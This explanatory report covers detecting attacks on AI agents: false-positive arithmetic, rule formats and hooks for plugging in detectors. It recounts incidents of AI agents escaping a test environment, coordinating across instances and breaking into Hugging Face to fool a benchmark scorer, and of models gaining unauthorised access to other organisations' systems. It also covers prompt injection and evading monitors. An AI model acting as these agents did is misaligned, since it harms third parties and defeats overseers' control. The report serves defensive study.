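Attacks were rare enough in SnortML's Common Crawl test to bring its precision down to 47.5%, and the effect can be far stronger. In the Manifund appeal, Lin gives ATR's false positive rate on harmless skills as 0.20%. Suppose the same rate applied to agents' sessions, and a company had one million sessions, of which 10 contained attacks. With perfect recall:

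```
false alerts = 999,990 × 0.002 ≈ 2,000
precision = 10 ÷ (10 + 2,000) ≈ 0.5%
```

An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, to find the 10 attacks. Raising recall from 50% to 100% would add only five alerts, while halving the false positive rate would remove 1,000.

The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. It shows what each rate would mean for this company, but it doesn't rank the detectors because the studies measured the rates on different material.

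| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alerts | Precision with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Llama Guard 3 on AgentDojo | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 2.2% | OpenAI Moderation on harmless prompts | 22,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.20% | ATR on harmless skills | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | Llama Guard 4 on harmless prompts | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | The rate at which half the alerts would be real | 10 | 50% |

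ATR's 0.20% false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. It comes from a test on 498 labelled skills, where ATR had 100% recall and 97.0% precision, which fits 32 correct alerts and one false one. With one false alarm in fewer than 500 harmless skills, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.2%. For the company with a million sessions, that means between 50 and 12,000 false alerts.

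Anthropic dealt with a problem of this kind in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (session logs) for similar cases.

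The first stage flagged 1.9% of transcripts (9.2 million) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. That is roughly one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. One person working full-time would have needed about 380 years to read all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each.

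An AI reviewer makes such low precision tolerable, but someone then has to know how often the reviewer is wrong. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search with 50% recall would do so about one time in 16. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

### ATR's scan of agent skills

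When ATR scanned 96,096 skills in April 2026, it flagged about 1,300 (1.35%) and catalogued 751 as malicious. At least one skill in 128 was therefore malicious, a far higher rate than the one attack session in 100,000 in the invented example.

This greatly affects precision. If ATR had perfect recall and a 0.20% false positive rate in both settings, about 80% of its alerts on skills would be correct, compared with 0.5% of its alerts on sessions.

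ATR reports a precision of at least 57.7% for the scan. This is a minimum because about 550 of the flagged skills were not confirmed as malicious, but some of them may be. If all of them were harmless, the false positive rate would be about 0.58%, nearly three times the advertised 0.20%. The advertised rate would be correct only if roughly 360 of them were malicious. Nobody has published labels showing how many are.

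The scan can't measure recall because nobody labelled the about 94,800 skills that ATR didn't flag, so any malicious skills the rules missed weren't counted.

The number of malicious skills is high partly because attackers published them in bulk. According to an older copy of the README, at least three groups had filled OpenClaw, one of the registries, with malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency wallets, Google Workspace tools and image generators. The 751 detections could therefore represent far fewer distinct attacks.

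The registries can also lower a detector's precision by removing malicious skills, even if the detector's rules stay the same. If they removed so many that only one skill in 10,000 was malicious, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.20% would have a precision of about 5%, even with perfect recall.

### Who can check the figures

Anyone can check ATR's 66.0% on hackaprompt by downloading the rules and running one command. The README also lists commands for the other test sets, and a file for each measurement records which version of the data was used. The project also publishes a collection of 64 evasion techniques, so outsiders can see which known weaknesses its maintainer has tested.

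Few people seem to have rerun ATR's tests. Help Net Security published many of the recall figures in June 2026, but it attributed them to ATR and did not rerun the tests itself. A rerun would confirm that the rules fire on 66.0% of the entries, but not that the entries resemble the attacks a particular company will face. For the 498 labelled skills, a rerun would also repeat any mistakes in the project's own labels.

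Outsiders can also test some closed classifiers. *GuardrailAgent* and *WebAgentGuard* sent their test cases to OpenAI's services and counted the answers, which requires an account and some money. A customer can do the same with its own session logs. So a closed classifier's recall and false positive rate aren't necessarily secret if the vendor sells access.

Repeating the test later is harder because the vendor may have changed the model. Cost can also limit repeat runs. *WARD* (2026), which compared 25 ways of detecting prompt injections against web agents, ran its guard models three times with identical results, but ran the closed services and the general open models only once, for lack of resources. *WARD* also had to leave out a detector called SnapGuard because its source code wasn't public.

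An outside test also can't show whether a vendor has the classifier switched on for all users. Constantin reported that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors for 11 months. During that time, a researcher could have tested the public service every day and found the filters working well.

Outsiders have the least access to the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents. These monitors have no customers and no public service to query, so an outsider can learn how well they work only from the company or from someone the company has given access.

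### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR is a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The report gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its models when its own staff use them. Some of the monitoring examines activity afterwards, while other safeguards can block an action.

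In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

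They had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic and had no way of knowing it. That reader still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is, because the examples remain private.

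This is one review of one company, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and had less access than Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Their finding shows that it is risky to rely on evidence a vendor has selected, even when everything the vendor published is true. It concerns the monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models, so it doesn't show that the classifiers on Fable are also weaker than they look.

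Anthropic could also have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and didn't alter its conclusions.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can help a developer find incidents it missed. Before searching 481 million transcripts, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 for the same kind of incident and found three. It didn't discover until August, while gathering material to share with METR, that the smaller scan had missed some relevant transcripts, including the fourth incident.

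### What vendors withhold, and why

METR had better access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report had more redactions. It is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about monitoring, but it gives the clearest account of why a vendor withholds evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

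That reason is partly commercial, but people who worry about a race between AI companies have grounds to accept it too. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This mostly lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, while the public report on ATR's rules gives them a number they can check.

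Smaller redactions are less of a problem. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public version.

Vendors have good reasons to withhold examples of failed monitoring. A detailed account of something a monitor missed could help an attacker, or a model that reads it, evade the monitor. Session logs may also contain customers' data. These are much weaker reasons to withhold totals. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a monitor caught, say, 80% of staged attacks.

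Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. ATR's results table comes closer to such claims than most vendor publications, because it lists the test set, its version and the number of cases for each figure. These details also made it possible to notice the error in the PINT row.

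If the test cases are published, however, developers can train a classifier on them or write rules to fit them, and a high score is then weak evidence that the detector works well. Cotra raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

An independent laboratory could avoid both problems by running every detector on a private set of session logs and publishing the scores. Vendors wouldn't have to reveal their weights, and Lin couldn't write rules to match the test. A similar test may be planned for the Agent Security Index, a directory of 102 tools for protecting AI agents. On 20 November 2026, its entries for Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor and Meta's guard models were all marked "Lab: pending".

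## Combining detectors and distributing updates

ATR's patterns miss reworded attacks, and Llama Guard 3 missed almost half of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, so anyone who runs AI agents will probably want more than one detector. The work this takes depends on composability, which is how easily people can combine, convert or exchange detectors from different makers.

The makers can agree on a rule syntax, so that many engines can read the same rule. They can also agree on names for log fields, so that a rule can find its data in logs from different products. Otherwise, even a rule with valid syntax won't fire on a log that uses a different name for the field it checks. Finally, they can agree on an attachment point, a place in a running system where a detector receives data and returns a verdict.

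### Converting rules

SigmaHQ lists more than 20 products and projects that use Sigma rules. One of them, the rule marketplace SOC Prime, translates the rules for more than 25 security products. Some vendors write converters for their own products. According to Citrix's *Sigma Rules & Converter*, Citrix maintains one for its monitoring software uberAgent but doesn't enable every Sigma rule by default.

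Verhoef's example lost its title and the warning about backups in conversion, which is a minor loss. Field names cause more trouble. Verhoef's converter had to change `a0` to `a0.keyword`, the name under which Elasticsearch keeps an exact copy of the text. Somebody has to maintain such a mapping for every log product, and a wrong mapping can produce a query that runs without an error but finds nothing. Sigma also has placeholder rules, which get their final meaning only when a user converts them. For instance, a rule about administrators' accounts might need each company's own list of administrators.

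YARA rules move between products more easily, because a file is the same sequence of bytes everywhere and a basic rule needs no field names. IBM's log product QRadar has an app that manages YARA and Sigma rules together. *The Devil Wears Markdown* ran public YARA rules on agent skills.

Snort's rules are only partly portable. Suricata can load Talos's ordinary rules, although Security Onion warns that Talos hasn't optimised them for it. Talos also distributes "shared object" rules, which are compiled code instead of text and don't work in Suricata. A company that runs Suricata can therefore use only some of the rules it pays for in a Snort subscription. Compiling rules helps a vendor hide them because compiled code is hard to read, but it also ties the rules to the vendor's own engine.

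ATR's command-line tool can export rules to Sigma, so in principle users can then use any of Sigma's converters. But Sigma has no built-in way to describe a tool call's arguments, so users still have to work out which log field contains them.

ATR rules lose information when they are converted for Sage, Gen Digital's tool. ATR has separate fields for the user's input, a tool's description, a tool's reply and several other kinds of text. The converter described in Lin's GitHub proposal, *threats*, merges seven of these fields into Sage's single content field. A pattern meant for hostile tool descriptions could then also match when a programmer types the same words into a file. The converter skips ATR rules that depend on behaviour or meaning instead of text patterns. It also changes "block" to "require approval" for rules with an ATR confidence below 0.85.

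Lin, posting as eeee2345 (2026), reported in *examples* that an importer for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit turned 421 ATR files into 1,681 rules. One ATR rule often contains several patterns, so rule counts from two products are not comparable.

### Field names for agents' logs

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, is working on shared field names for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call.

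With these names, someone could write a Sigma rule for an AI agent that removes the protection from an immutable file. This version is invented:

```
detection:
    selection:
        gen_ai.tool.name: 'shell'
        gen_ai.tool.call.arguments|contains: 'chattr -i'
    condition: selection
```

Without shared field names, the rule's author would need to write a separate version for each agent's log format. Even with OpenTelemetry's field names, the rule works only for agents whose command-line tool is named "shell". Another developer may have named the same tool "terminal", since the field names don't determine what developers call their tools.

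Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, argues that proprietary field names tie customers to one monitoring product, because switching means changing how their software records everything. Groves works for Datadog, which sells such a product and would presumably lose some customers if switching were easier. Some agents already use the shared names. Claude Code sets many of them, including the tool's name and the conversation's identifier, according to Honeycomb, another monitoring company. Users can remap other fields before the data reach Honeycomb.

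The names are not yet stable. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, such as the replacement of `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in 1.37. A rule that searched for the old name would stop matching once the agent's logging software switched to the new one, and the analyst would simply see no alerts. OpenTelemetry still classed the conventions as "Development" in May 2026. By August they had moved to their own repository with the same status, and TrueFoundry advised companies to adopt them but track the version.

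The fields identify the software that ran but, as TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out, they don't record who authorised the agent to act or within what limits. Detection rules need that information as much as auditors do, for instance to distinguish an administrator's `chattr -i` from an intruder's.

### Attaching an outside detector

A developer can put a detector directly into an agent's code. Google's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR) guardrail plugin for ADK* describes how to do this with the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for building agents. After the developer registers the plugin once, it checks the user's message, the full request to the model and the arguments of every tool call. By default, it blocks anything that matches a rule of high or critical severity. The plugin runs on the developer's machine and needs no account or network connection.

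The plugin uses pyATR, the Python version of ATR's engine, which supports fewer kinds of detection than the format allows. According to PyPI, the Python package catalogue, pyATR matches patterns but can't follow a sequence of events or use a language model as a judge. It could check each step of the website task in the Quarry example, but it couldn't connect the step that read the password with the request three steps later.

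Customers of a finished product such as Claude can't add a plugin to its code. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Inference hooks*, introduced another way to attach a detector. A hook is a point where one program pauses and calls another. This one lets a company on the Claude Enterprise plan have its own security server, or a vendor's, check each request before Claude reads it.

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* documentation says that when a user submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation so far to the company's server and waits, by default for up to five seconds, for an answer of "allow" or "deny". If the server denies the request, the model never receives it, and the user sees an explanation with text from the server and the company's administrators.

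Levi (2026), in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, points out that the hooks protect agents better than the term "prompt filter" suggests. Each time an agent calls a tool, the result goes back to the model in a new request, which the security server can inspect first. If an agent opens a web page containing a prompt injection, the server receives the injected text before Claude does. When Levi wrote this in August, the server could check only what went into the model. Anthropic has since added an optional check on the tool calls in Claude's replies before they run.

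The hooks show that a developer can keep its model closed and still let customers use outside detectors. Anthropic's announcement lists Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as compatible vendors, and Cisco has connected its closed AI Defense product to the hooks. A company could also write a small server that runs ATR's rules on the conversation, because Anthropic publishes its message format. Levi, who writes for a security vendor, found the hooks more open than Google's and Microsoft's equivalents, where the customer configures a filter that the platform runs.

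Outside detectors still receive less information than Anthropic's own. They get the text of the conversation, tool calls and text extracted from attachments, but not system prompts, images or the activations that Anthropic's probe uses. The server can only allow or deny a whole request, so it can't, for example, remove a credit card number from a long document. The hooks don't cover companies that use Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

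The company also has to decide whether Anthropic should block or allow requests when the company's security server fails. Blocking them stops everyone's work, but allowing them means they go through unchecked. According to Levi, the default in August was to allow them. Levi also warned that a server with too low a limit on message size would reject the longest conversations, which would then go through unchecked under that default.

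Agent Control, an open-source project from the AI monitoring company Galileo, offers a similar attachment point for agents that companies build themselves. *Securing the Agentic Future*, by Sheth and Sambamoorthy, describes Cisco's closed detector as one of the evaluators a developer can select. The example configuration allows the output if Cisco's service returns an error. This is convenient, but an outage at a vendor can then switch off part of a customer's monitoring while the agents keep running.

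### DefenseClaw's rule packs

Cisco's DefenseClaw can combine written rules, a language model and the company's commercial service. Cisco released the tool in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco debuts new AI agent security features, open-source DefenseClaw tool* (2026). Its rules come in packs, folders of YAML files that contain patterns, instructions for the language model and exceptions. Cisco's *Rule packs* lists 128 rules, including 26 for dangerous commands and 22 for passwords, keys and other secrets. Each rule has a severity and a confidence score. For example, formatting a disk is rated "critical" with a confidence of 0.90, and running a command with administrator rights is rated "low" with a confidence of 0.50.

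Users can choose between packs called "permissive", "default" and "strict". Cisco's table gives the same 128 rules for all three, although the text describes the strict pack as having extra rules and the permissive one as a subset. The packs differ more clearly in how they handle a match. According to Cisco's *Policies*, the permissive pack only records it. The default pack blocks serious matches and refers medium-severity ones to a person, while the strict pack also blocks most medium-severity matches.

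A company can copy a rule pack and add its own rules in a separate file, so that they don't conflict with Cisco's updates. Exceptions go in another file, and each can have a reason and an expiry date. This makes it easy to use somebody else's general rules and keep the exceptions private. However, DefenseClaw has no tool for checking rule packs and replaces a missing or corrupt file with the built-in version, so a company that makes a typing error in its own copy may be running Cisco's rules without realising it.

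ATR and DefenseClaw both use YAML and regular expressions, but their files have different layouts, so ATR rules need converting before DefenseClaw can use them. Cisco's sample pattern for detecting prompt injections is nearly identical to the one in ATR's README.

### Combining verdicts

DefenseClaw's administrators can choose how to combine the rules with the language model, which Cisco calls the judge. According to Cisco's *Tuning*, they can use only the rules, run the rules first and then bring in the judge, or start with the judge. They can also treat findings from Cisco AI Defense as authoritative (the default), treat them as advisory, or ignore them.

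An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A company has 100,000 harmless sessions and 100 attacks. Its rule catches 60% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, while its classifier catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

Suppose the two detectors' mistakes are independent. Among attacks, the classifier is then just as likely to catch one that the rule missed as one that the rule caught. Among harmless sessions, a false alarm from the rule makes one from the classifier no more likely. The combined rates are:

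```
alert if either fires:
  recall              = 1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.80)  = 0.92
  false positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.011

alert only if both fire:
  recall              = 0.60 × 0.80  = 0.48
  false positive rate = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
```

For this company, that would mean:

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
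| Classifier alone | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Alert if either fires | 92 | 1,099 | 7.7% |
| Alert only if both fire | 48 | 1 | 98.0% |

Alerting when either detector fires catches the most attacks but produces more than a thousand false alarms for someone to review. Requiring both to fire nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half of the attacks. A company could block automatically when the detectors agree and send cases flagged by only one to an analyst.

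Real detectors' mistakes are rarely independent. A crude attack tends to set off both the rule and the classifier, and so does an analyst's harmless email that quotes such an attack. In the worst case, the classifier flags every session that the rule flags, whether harmful or not. Alerting when either fires then gives the same results as the classifier alone, and requiring both gives the same results as the rule alone, so the company gains nothing from combining them. Even if only 10 of the rule's 100 false alarms also set off the classifier, requiring both produces 10 false alarms instead of the one expected if the mistakes were independent.

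The best classifier to combine with a rule is therefore one that catches the attacks the rule misses, even if another classifier has higher recall. If the 80 attacks this classifier caught included all 40 that the rule missed, the two together would catch all 100. A company can measure the overlap by running both on the same labelled logs.

A company can save money by running the classifier only on sessions that the rule has flagged, but then it can never catch more than the rule's 60 attacks. DefenseClaw has a setting that controls whether the judge also checks content that the rules did not flag. Cisco advises switching this off only if cost matters more than recall.

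Companies with three or more detectors can also take a majority vote. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes how Microsoft's toolkit uses this kind of voting among models to defend against attempts to corrupt an agent's memory. Voting, too, is less reliable if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Automatic updates and who reviews them

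A shared ruleset is most useful if new rules reach users quickly. Security Onion downloads network rules every day and copies changes to all of an organisation's sensors within 15 minutes. Microsoft's toolkit imports ATR's rules automatically every week. A faulty rule can spread just as quickly through such an import, and Lin is the only person at ATR who can catch it beforehand.

Contributors can introduce faults into shared rules by accident or on purpose. When a faulty rule blocks legitimate work, users soon complain. A change that makes a rule too narrow is harder to notice, partly because it looks like a routine attempt to reduce false alarms.

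SigmaHQ relies on professional detection engineers to review one another's rules. ATR asks contributors to run automatic validation and the rule's own tests before proposing a rule, and it turns confirmed false alarms into permanent test cases. It also invites contributors to have an AI coding agent write the rule and then review the result themselves. These checks are useful against careless mistakes but weaker against a contributor who deliberately writes a bad rule along with tests it passes.

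The projects that import ATR's rules therefore need to review them too. In May, Lin proposed adding an import command to the core of Microsoft's toolkit. Microsoft's AI review agents asked for documentation, tests and better error handling, and found no security issues. Imran Siddique, a maintainer, objected that the core would depend on an outside project. Lin moved the importer to the toolkit's examples folder, and Siddique merged it on 18 May. The first 15 ATR rules had also gone into that folder in April, so "adopted by Microsoft" may suggest closer integration than there is.

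Gen Digital's review of Lin's proposal for Sage was more thorough. Lin wanted to add a weekly workflow, switched off by default, that would convert new ATR rules and draft a change for Gen Digital to approve. The reviewer liked the idea of importing rules but rejected the workflow because it would have given two outside software packages permission to alter Sage's code. An attacker who took over either package could have bypassed the approval step. Sage's maintainers were willing to let someone run the conversion by hand.

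The reviewer also rejected three of the seven new rules. One fired on phrases common in documentation, another on code found in many ordinary web projects, and the third on almost any shell script. ATR had reported no false alarms from the original rules on 432 harmless skills, but Sage's users write software with AI agents, and their files look very different from those skills. Gen Digital had already removed some rules from Lin's previous contribution for the same reason. Lin agreed, dropped the workflow and the three rules, and added tests for the remaining four.

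This is good evidence that open review can work, since a reader found mistakes that the project's own tests had missed and explained them in public. It also shows why review is hard to automate, since a rule that works well in one product can be a nuisance in another, and the second product's maintainers are most likely to know.

Software projects often pin outside packages, which means they use one exact version until somebody approves a newer one. Microsoft's toolkit pins its dependencies and identifies them by hash, according to Help Net Security, so nobody can swap in altered code under the same version number. Pinning a ruleset would protect users from a bad update but would also delay good ones, as Snort's 30-day wait does.

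### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A vendor that controls every step of distribution can still send out a faulty rule. On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes an engine in the company's Falcon software that matches activity on a computer against regular expressions. CrowdStrike sends new patterns to this engine in "channel files", which are data and not program code, so it can respond to new attacks without updating the engine.

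In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a detection type for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the engine received only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every early pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the engine never had to read that field.

One of the two patterns that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The engine tried to read a 21st value, which didn't exist, and so read past the end of its list. Falcon runs partly inside the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer instead of one program.

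CrowdStrike's validation program checked the new patterns, but it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. The automatic tests used 12 cases, all with the wildcard, so they had the same weakness as ATR's self-tests. CrowdStrike didn't release the file in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1% of those eight million devices and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 would have failed.

Publishing the pattern probably wouldn't have prevented the outage. Its text contained no error, and to spot the problem a reader would have needed to know how many inputs the closed engine supplied. An open engine would have let outsiders look for the mismatch, but they might well have missed it too, since it caused no trouble for months. ClamAV's practice of loading new signatures before replacing the old ones might not have helped either, because Falcon crashed after loading the file, when it checked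 the next event.

CrowdStrike's most useful fixes would suit open and closed projects equally. It now releases patterns to a small test group first and watches for crashes and sudden increases in false alarms before releasing them to larger groups. Customers can choose where and when they install updates. CrowdStrike also corrected the engine and hired two outside companies to check its proprietary code for mistakes.

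Some detectors for AI agents already have similar controls. Anthropic's hooks can run in a "shadow mode" that records verdicts without blocking anyone, or check only a chosen percentage of requests. Cisco suggests letting a new DefenseClaw rule record its findings for a week before it can block anything. That delay is risky if attackers are already using the technique the rule detects, but the rule can still alert an analyst in the meantime. Waiting makes most sense for automatic blocking, because a bad rule would stop every agent that uses it.

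## Where AI agents differ from networks and files

CrowdStrike's staged releases would work as well for AI agent detectors as for Windows detectors. Other lessons from Snort, ClamAV and Sigma are harder to transfer. Attackers can write to an agent in ordinary language, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps it has permission to take, sometimes without any attacker involved. The evidence of what it did is often split between companies.

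### Countless wordings, fewer actions

Many Snort rules are written to detect an attack on a particular software flaw, and the flaw limits how much the attack can vary. Prompt injections have no such limit, so an email that gets a banking agent to pay a stranger could be an order, a polite request or a fake invoice, in any language the model reads. ATR's rules caught none of the reworded attacks in two of its test sets.

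But the money moves only if the agent calls its payment tool, and that call has to include a recipient and an amount. A company could require a person to approve any payment to an account it hasn't paid before. This would cover every wording of the email, including ones nobody has thought of.

Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring vendor Coralogix, recommends this approach in an interview by Zorz (2026), *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. Assaraf's team puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint compares each proposed action with the agent's identity and current permissions, the target, and the sensitivity of the data. It might allow a read-only database query automatically, ask a person to approve a change, and block a deletion.

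Checks like these contain less to share than an ATR rule does. The general part of the payment rule fits in one sentence, and the rest is the company's own list of payees.

The approach works best for agents with a few narrow tools. A coding agent usually has a tool that runs any command, so a rule has to examine the command itself. By making small changes to commands, Uetz and colleagues could fully evade 38% of the Sigma rules they tested. Some harm involves no tool call. If a planted web page persuades an agent to recommend a fraudulent supplier, the harm is in its answer to the user.

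Another problem is that harmless agents often act like intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses a week of alerts from June 2026 on Windows computers where people were using coding agents. Among the rules that blocked something an agent had started, those for credential theft accounted for 56.2% of hits, measured by the number of machines. One cause was a popular add-on that controls a web browser and decrypts its stored credentials, as password-stealing malware does.

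In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows utility that attackers often misuse, and a rule blocked the attempt. The agent tried several variations and then switched to a second utility, which another rule blocked. Sophos points out that changing tactics like this used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

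Sophos doesn't report how many agents ran without setting off a rule, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from its figures. Sophos thinks some of the rules should keep firing, because decrypting stored passwords is risky whoever does it. But rules that were precise when only people used a computer will probably raise more false alarms once agents use it too, so companies that reuse Sigma's rules to monitor agents should expect to retune them.

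### Harm spread over many steps

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days, according to its report *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

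Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions averaged nearly three a minute from 9 to 13 July, a period longer than the break-in because it includes preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking benchmarks.

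Antipov says most of the actions looked like ordinary operations. Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), describes them a little differently, saying that most "failed" and "went nowhere". A single failed request looks ordinary because people and programs make mistakes all day, but thousands of failures can be a warning sign. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud service was in a mode that only simulates the action. A rule that detects only actual destruction would therefore have missed these requests.

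SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early reconnaissance as a series of probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. This is the strongest case for rules like Quarry's, which evaluate a whole session rather than each step alone. But Cisco only inferred from the published timeline where Quarry might have raised an alert, and hadn't run it on the real logs. The exercise therefore can't show whether the alerts would have come in time, or how many false alarms the rules would raise on agents that stayed within their limits.

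Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, argues that existing rules already cover much of the attack. Human intruders also work in stages, and Elastic matched the stages of this intrusion to its existing rules. It prefers to detect outcomes, such as a server process starting a program it has no reason to run, or someone collecting credentials and then using them. Elastic considers sequences useful but easier to evade than these single events. Its evidence has the same weakness as Cisco's, because Elastic worked from public reports and replayed the attack with mock data. Elastic doesn't claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried.

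Cisco and Elastic may both be right, but about different kinds of machines. Hugging Face's production servers do a narrow job, so an unexpected program on one of them is suspicious whether a person or an AI model started it. Sigma and Elastic rules suit that situation well. Sophos found that agents routinely start programs and read credentials on computers where they are supposed to work, so a single event there is weaker evidence, and its place in a sequence matters more.

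A sequence rule needs a time limit, however. Cisco's example allows four steps between reading a password and contacting an outside server. Suppose 5% of an agent's ordinary steps contact an outside server, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the next four steps does so is:

```
4 steps:   1 − 0.95⁴   ≈ 19%
50 steps:  1 − 0.95⁵⁰  ≈ 92%
```

With a limit of 50 steps, the rule would fire on nearly every session in which an agent reads a password. To catch slower thefts, a company has to add other tests, such as whether the agent has contacted that server before.

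The July sequence also ran across many agents. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. They shared what they learned, so one agent could continue where another had stopped. A rule that follows one session log at a time can miss a sequence spread over several. Network defenders have the same problem when an intruder moves between computers, and they handle it by collecting the logs in one place.

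Detection was only part of what went wrong. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were already misusing an internal service. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test, and no rule format would have helped with that decision. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

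### Who can see the evidence

When a company uses an agent built on somebody else's model, the model's developer may be able to read its reasoning and measure its activations. The company sees the agent's tool calls and what happens on its own systems. Someone like Lin, who writes detection rules for strangers to use, may see none of this.

The July incident divided the evidence a little differently, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents, while Hugging Face was the victim:

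| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform's logs, and some of the agents' logs from an outside system | The agents' reasoning and, at first, the identity of the model |
| OpenAI | The agents' actions and reasoning | At first, Hugging Face's records |
| METR's investigators | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Permission to publish more than 30 word-for-word passages of reasoning |
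| Cisco and Elastic | Published accounts | The logs |

Reading an agent's reasoning can change what investigators think happened. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigators, who had read the reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

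Even the reasoning did not settle the question, since OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR also warns that its three investigators had too much text to read and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

OpenAI says that if its present system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside company couldn't build that monitor without access to the reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false positive rate. Before July, OpenAI could have read the reasoning of all these agents, but it concentrated on those its staff used for coding and paid less attention to research tests, where the incident arose.

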